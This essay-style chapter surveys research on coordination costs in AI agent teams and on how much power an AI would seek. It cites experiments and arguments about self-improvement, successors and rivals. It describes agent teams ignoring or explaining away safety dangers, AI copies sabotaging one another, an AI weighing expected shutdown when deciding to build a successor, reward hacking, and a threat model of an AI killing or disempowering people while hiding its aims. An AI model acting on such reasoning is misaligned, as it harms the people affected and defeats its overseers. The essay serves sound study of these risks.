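Agents with a shared goal can still neglect parts of it. An earlier study by Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

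The two goals conflicted, so the agents had to decide which one to give up. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a program that treated only 27 patients, all of them with sepsis, would spend $1,445 per patient.

A team with one manager and eight programmers put much more weight on saving money than a single agent did, which leaned towards catching cases. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6 and five for Opus 4.1. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. So greater capability doesn't reliably reduce this problem, although it did reduce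 the collaboration tax on puzzles.

The team missed more cases, which also saved money, so whether it did worse depends on how much each goal matters. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard, which seems reasonable when the instructions say that a missed case is fatal.

They trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Programmers who had each written one part were less likely to test the whole program. When they did find a danger, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's concern. Developers usually want an agent to keep to its assigned task, but here nobody was assigned to check that the whole program was safe.

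Group chats didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety failed too. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down what a safe system had to do and put one programmer in charge of meeting that standard, with permission to change any file. With this arrangement, the teams caught about as many cases as a single agent, even in their worst runs. The safety lead was one of the eight existing programmers, so the team stayed the same size.

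## Which costs shrink as an agent becomes more capable

More capable AI models lost less than weaker ones when they had to pool information, but on the hospital task the most capable of five models had the largest gap between a team and a single agent. Whether an agent outgrows a cost depends on what causes it. Most of the costs in the earlier examples have one of four causes:

| Cause | Examples | What greater capability does |
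|---|---|---|
| Limited thinking | Choosing the wrong tool, planning too far ahead | Lowers the cost, sometimes almost to nothing |
| Conflicting interests | Managers who keep a division, groups that raid a budget | Removes the cost only if the parts come to want the same thing |
| Physics | Distance, delay, decay | Lowers the cost, but not below a minimum |
| Rivals | Coalitions, higher prices, being the first target | Leaves the cost in place unless the agent pulls ahead |

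Some costs have several causes at once. A slow company may have confused managers, quarrelling divisions and offices in different time zones.

### A limit can remain and still be very large

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agent gets a benefit of √R from holding R units of a resource and pays a carrying cost of kR. One more unit brings in 1/(2√R), which falls as R grows, and always costs k. The agent should stop where the two are equal, at

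R = 1/(4k²).

| Carrying cost per unit (k) | Stopping point | Left over at that point | Amount at which costs use up the whole benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 25 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | 250 | 1,000,000 |

When k falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the stopping point rises from 25 to 100 units. An agent with k = 0.1 would get no net benefit from holding 100 units, which is the best amount for an agent with k = 0.05. There is a stopping point whenever k is above zero, but it can be far more than anyone else could spare.

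How far the stopping point moves depends on how costs grow. If the agent had to coordinate every unit with every other, the carrying cost would be roughly kR², and halving k would raise the stopping point by only 59%.

Some resources also lower k. An agent with more computing power can watch its equipment more closely and make fewer mistakes with it. Suppose k is 0.1 at one unit of computing power and halves each time computing power grows sixteenfold. The stopping point is then about 1,975 instead of 25. If k halves each time computing power quadruples, the total cost is always a tenth of the benefit, so there is no stopping point.

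### Mistakes and inconsistency

Costs that come from limited thinking can fall quickly. In the noisy-choice model, doubling an agent's precision squares the number of worthless options it takes to halve the agent's value. But more capable models don't always become more consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

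A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has high bias, and one that picks a different answer each time has high variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. To measure it, they gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. This is partly because hard questions take longer. But when the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, and their errors were still much more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but less coherent errors on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

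Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 8, and a large one has 1 and 3. The total error falls from 16 to 4, but incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. So a rise in incoherence doesn't by itself mean that larger models would manage resources worse.

More computing power can also reduce variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged E answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same. Averaging four answers from the large model in the example would cut its variance from 3 to 0.75 and its total error from 4 to 1.75. An agent can compare several plans this way before it acts, but it can't repeat and average an irreversible action, such as demolishing a building.

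Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. An AI that failed this way might be bad at accumulating resources, because it would sometimes abandon or wreck what it had gathered. However, the study tested models from 2025, mostly on exam questions or software repairs, so we can infer little from it about how a much more capable agent would run a power grid for years.

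### Copies that share goals and knowledge

An AI that needs help can copy itself. Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines copies of one AI chief executive replacing all of Google's 30,000 middle managers. These copies would have no private interests to pursue. They would also pass on what they learned in its stored form rather than in words, so Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication".

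In Williamson's model of hierarchies, preserving nearly all of the top manager's intentions at each handover would remove most of the limit on a firm's size. If each handover preserved 99.9% of them instead of 90%, ten handovers would preserve 99% instead of 35%. Patel uses Coase's theory to argue that firms would probably become much larger than they are now. He doesn't think one firm would necessarily take over the whole economy, because a firm's internal plans need an outside test, which markets provide through profits and losses. He is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

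Patel also expects a worse conflict between the AI workers, who would know everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing. The same change could therefore lower agency costs for an AI running a firm but raise them for the firm's shareholders.

In *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, Neyer (2022) doubts that an AI could safely copy itself. A copy in another data centre might come to disagree with the original, or a hardware fault might change its behaviour. If each concluded that the other was damaged, they would have no obvious way to settle the disagreement. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that he might not fully trust copies of himself, but would trust them far more than he trusts the rest of the world.

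Another commenter, Donald Hobson, suggested having three copies take a majority vote. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. But copies are likely to share many flaws, and a vote can't correct a mistake that all three make, just as averaging did not reduce bias in o4-mini.

Ngo is probably right about trust, but copies can still conflict. When Anthropic gave copies of one model incompatible orders, the copies sabotaged one another. To avoid this, copies need compatible instructions and a way to share what they learn. A capable AI may be able to arrange both, whereas a company can't give its employees one another's memories. This is a good reason to expect internal conflict to harm an AI less than it harms a firm, but not to expect the harm to disappear.

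### How much a million copies would add

Copies that never disagreed might still add little to one another's work. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running more agents at once mainly speeds up work and helps much less with harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on hard problems often shrink very quickly as agents are added, and may stop. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He also reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew by only 60%.

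The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how quickly the returns from adding agents diminish. According to Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 475*, Ord found that multiplying the number of agents by ten improves performance as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to do equally well, but could in theory finish in half the time. If the same rate held at every scale, which nobody has shown, a million agents would perform as well as one agent given about 700 to 16,000 times as many tokens.

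In Ord's example, four agents provide about twice the benefit of one, so the benefit grows roughly with the square root of the number of agents, as assumed in the earlier illustration. The best number of agents would then quadruple each time the cost of running an agent halved.

A single agent can't always make use of extra tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that one of Anthropic's research systems uses 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one. A single agent using that many tokens would have to keep track of more text than current models can handle well.

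Agents can also do much better by sharing discoveries. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, let agents with no assigned roles leave files for one another. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team matched the success rate of four times as many agents working separately, and its advantage grew with its size. In another test, agents tried to shrink a program that recognizes handwritten digits. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working together got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four working separately and 2,461 for the best human solution.

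Park and colleagues found that separate agents may still do better when computing power is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress. Their results suggest that Naam is too pessimistic about problems where agents can tell whether they are making progress. He may still be right about research where agents can't tell for months.

The limit on useful copies may also rise over time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats how fast technology raises this limit as a separate factor in whether AI research could keep accelerating itself. Naam says the returns may change. The economics writer Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, isn't sure how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving.

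### Successors with goals of their own

An AI could also try to gain power by building a more capable successor. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) argues that most AIs able to do this would have very good reasons not to. For example, if an AI that makes paperclips built a more powerful AI to collect steel, the new AI might start dismantling the computers its maker runs on and win the resulting fight.

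Copying the original goal into the successor may not solve the problem. If the first AI values only the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with an exact copy of that goal could value only the ones it makes. The successor would then have a reason to get rid of the first AI and take its supplies. Salib argues that an AI that modifies its own code faces the same risk. If its values drifted, the new version would want to keep its new goals rather than change back.

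According to Salib, whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger, and ensuring that the improved system keeps the same goals. An AI with only the first may go ahead without seeing the risk. One with the first two should wait, and one with all three can go ahead safely. Salib thinks an AI of roughly human ability would see the danger but not know how to avoid it. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at about that point, "at least if AIs have their way."

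The fear of successors is thus unusual among the costs of gaining power, because greater capability first creates it and later removes it.

The argument is weaker if an AI has a lot to gain or little to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can achieve 10 units of its goal as it is, while a successor would achieve 100 if it kept that goal and none if it didn't. An AI that maximizes expected value would build the successor if the chance of keeping the goal were above 10%. If it expected people to shut it down soon, it would accept even worse odds.

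Competition could also produce a successor despite the fear, since one careless AI might build it even if 99 others refused. Salib replies that AIs may be better than people at cooperating to prevent such a race. But as long as people decide whether to train the next model, the current model's reluctance won't stop them.

### Distance, delay and decay

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model leaves out decay, and Neyer argues that this matters because an agent has to monitor every new holding. A faulty sensor might lead an AI to plan a mine where there is nothing to extract. An AI also depends on power plants, chip factories and the people who run them. As it grows, it may find it harder to tell what it can take without destroying something it needs. Neyer concludes that looking after other agents may be an AI's safest policy.

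Ngo thinks this is a good argument against suddenly killing everyone, but not against gradually automating people's work. Hobson expects an advanced AI to have so many backups and such good repair systems that it would hardly ever break down. In the same discussion, Neyer, who worked on data-centre reliability at Google, says that even getting a robot to plug an optical cable back in reliably is very hard. That difficulty may protect people for a while, but a more capable AI would be better at solving such problems.

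Greater capability can't make signals travel faster than light. A message takes at least 0.13 seconds to travel halfway around the Earth's surface and back, and more than eight years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun and return. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a second could make about 130 during the 0.13-second trip. If it learned to think ten times as fast, it could make about 1,300, so the same distance would be a greater obstacle to central control.

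In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) argues that advanced civilizations would probably stay compact. He compares an "empire-state", which spreads across the stars, with a "city-state", which stays near home and concentrates on using its resources efficiently. He argues that expanding beyond some size makes a civilization less efficient because delay, limited bandwidth and noise impair its communications. He calls both models oversimplified and extreme.

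Ćirković also thinks a civilization of machines would lose most of its reasons to expand. Natural selection gave living things their drives to reproduce and fill every habitat, and machines need not inherit those drives. Advanced machines would also need less from far away because they could get more energy nearby. Fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, while the gravitational field of a dead star holds at least ten times as much.

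*Fermi's Paradox* (2009), also by Ćirković, describes a related proposal by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum that large-scale expansion between stars is infeasible because of the costs of sustaining it. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, which he wrote with Robert Bradbury, adds that colonial expansion has been an exception in human history. But a few expanding states were enough to take over much of the world.

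Using resources more efficiently reduces an agent's needs only if it wants a fixed amount of something. If a factory needs to make 100 chairs and learns to get two from each plank instead of one, it needs 50 planks instead of 100. An agent that always wants more will instead seek more resources as it becomes more efficient, because each extra unit is now worth more to it. In the square-root example, doubling the benefit of any given amount of resources quadruples the amount at which the agent stops acquiring more. Such an agent would want distant resources even if it had no inherited drive to spread.

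Ćirković assumes that an advanced civilization would use all the energy of its home planetary system, so even a city-state could be disastrous for anyone who shared its planet. If an AI were built on Earth, distance would mainly protect things far from Earth.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an AI with no concern for people would leave the Earth's resources alone only if taking them would use more resources than it gained. They find this implausible because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and its plants and other organic matter hold about 100 million joules more. Better sources elsewhere wouldn't be enough to protect the Earth, because the AI could use both. An AI that could manage only a few projects at a time might start with the better sources, but this protection would weaken as the AI became more capable.

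### Rivals that improve as well

An agent's rivals may become more capable at the same time. In an invented example, two AIs compete for a resource worth 100. Each AI's effort is weighted by how effective it is, and its chance of winning is its share of the weighted total. Each chooses the level of effort that serves it best, given the other's effort.

| Situation | Each AI spends | Chance that the first wins | First AI's average gain | Second AI's average gain |
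|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally effective | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Both become twice as effective | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| The first is nine times as effective as the second | 9 | 90% | 81 | 1 |

If both agents improve equally, each still loses a quarter of the resource's value to the contest. But an agent that becomes much more capable than its rival spends less on the contest and keeps most of the gain.

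An AI with a large lead also has one less reason for restraint. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that an AI will trade and cooperate only as long as this gains it more than taking resources by force. People could rely on trade with an AI about as strong as all of humanity, but not with a much stronger one.

Tarsney concludes that we can better predict that an agent will seek power if it has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Most positions can't be ranked by power, but near-absolute power comes much closer to including everything that other positions offer. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and one position lets an agent give any of them a 98% chance, leaving 1% for each of the others. That position includes everything offered by any other position in which each outcome always keeps at least a 1% chance.

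When there are many strong agents, a new resource usually gives its owner a much smaller advantage and may provoke the others to unite against the owner. An agent might then prefer to keep its allies rather than acquire the resource, and we would need to know more about its goals to predict its choice.

But rivals can also lead an agent to take things it has no use for. Suppose an AI would gain 5 from a mine and lose 8 by holding it. With no rivals, the AI would leave the mine alone. If a rival would otherwise take the mine and use it to do the AI 10 worth of damage, the AI is better off taking it and losing 3. Destroying the mine might lose it even less. Ćirković lists reducing competition among the biological motives for expansion, but machines with rivals would have this motive too.

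These rivals could be people. Tarsney mentions the possibility that a superintelligent AI's best way to gain power would include killing or enslaving people so that they couldn't threaten it later. High carrying costs would give people little protection from an AI that wanted to deny them resources but didn't want to use those resources itself.

### How much power an AI would seek

Thorstad objects that an AI that sought some power would not necessarily seek enough to disempower humanity. He accepts that AIs may have somewhat undesirable goals, but argues that the case for catastrophe depends on far worse ones. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would technically be misaligned. To be catastrophic, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control, or value something else so much that it outweighed this loss.

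The square-root example can include an AI's concern for others as an additional cost. If the AI counts the harm from taking each unit as a loss of 0.1, and the carrying cost is also 0.1 per unit, it stops at about 6 units instead of the 25 it would take without that concern. If the carrying cost falls to zero, concern for others alone makes it stop at 25. That limit doesn't weaken as the AI becomes more capable, provided its goals stay the same. But if the AI valued what it could do with the resource 100 times as much, it would stop at 250,000 units, again with no carrying cost.

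Thorstad doubts that developers would build an AI with such extreme goals by accident. In one well-known failure, an AI trained to open chests learned to collect keys instead. Thorstad argues that broadly trained systems are less likely to make such mistakes. He also asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

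The refusal shows that the model understood why the plan was wrong, but it is weaker evidence of what a powerful AI would do. As Thorstad acknowledges, an AI that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to tell them so. To learn how far an AI would go in taking resources from people, researchers need evidence of what it does when it could gain by taking them and believes nobody can stop it.
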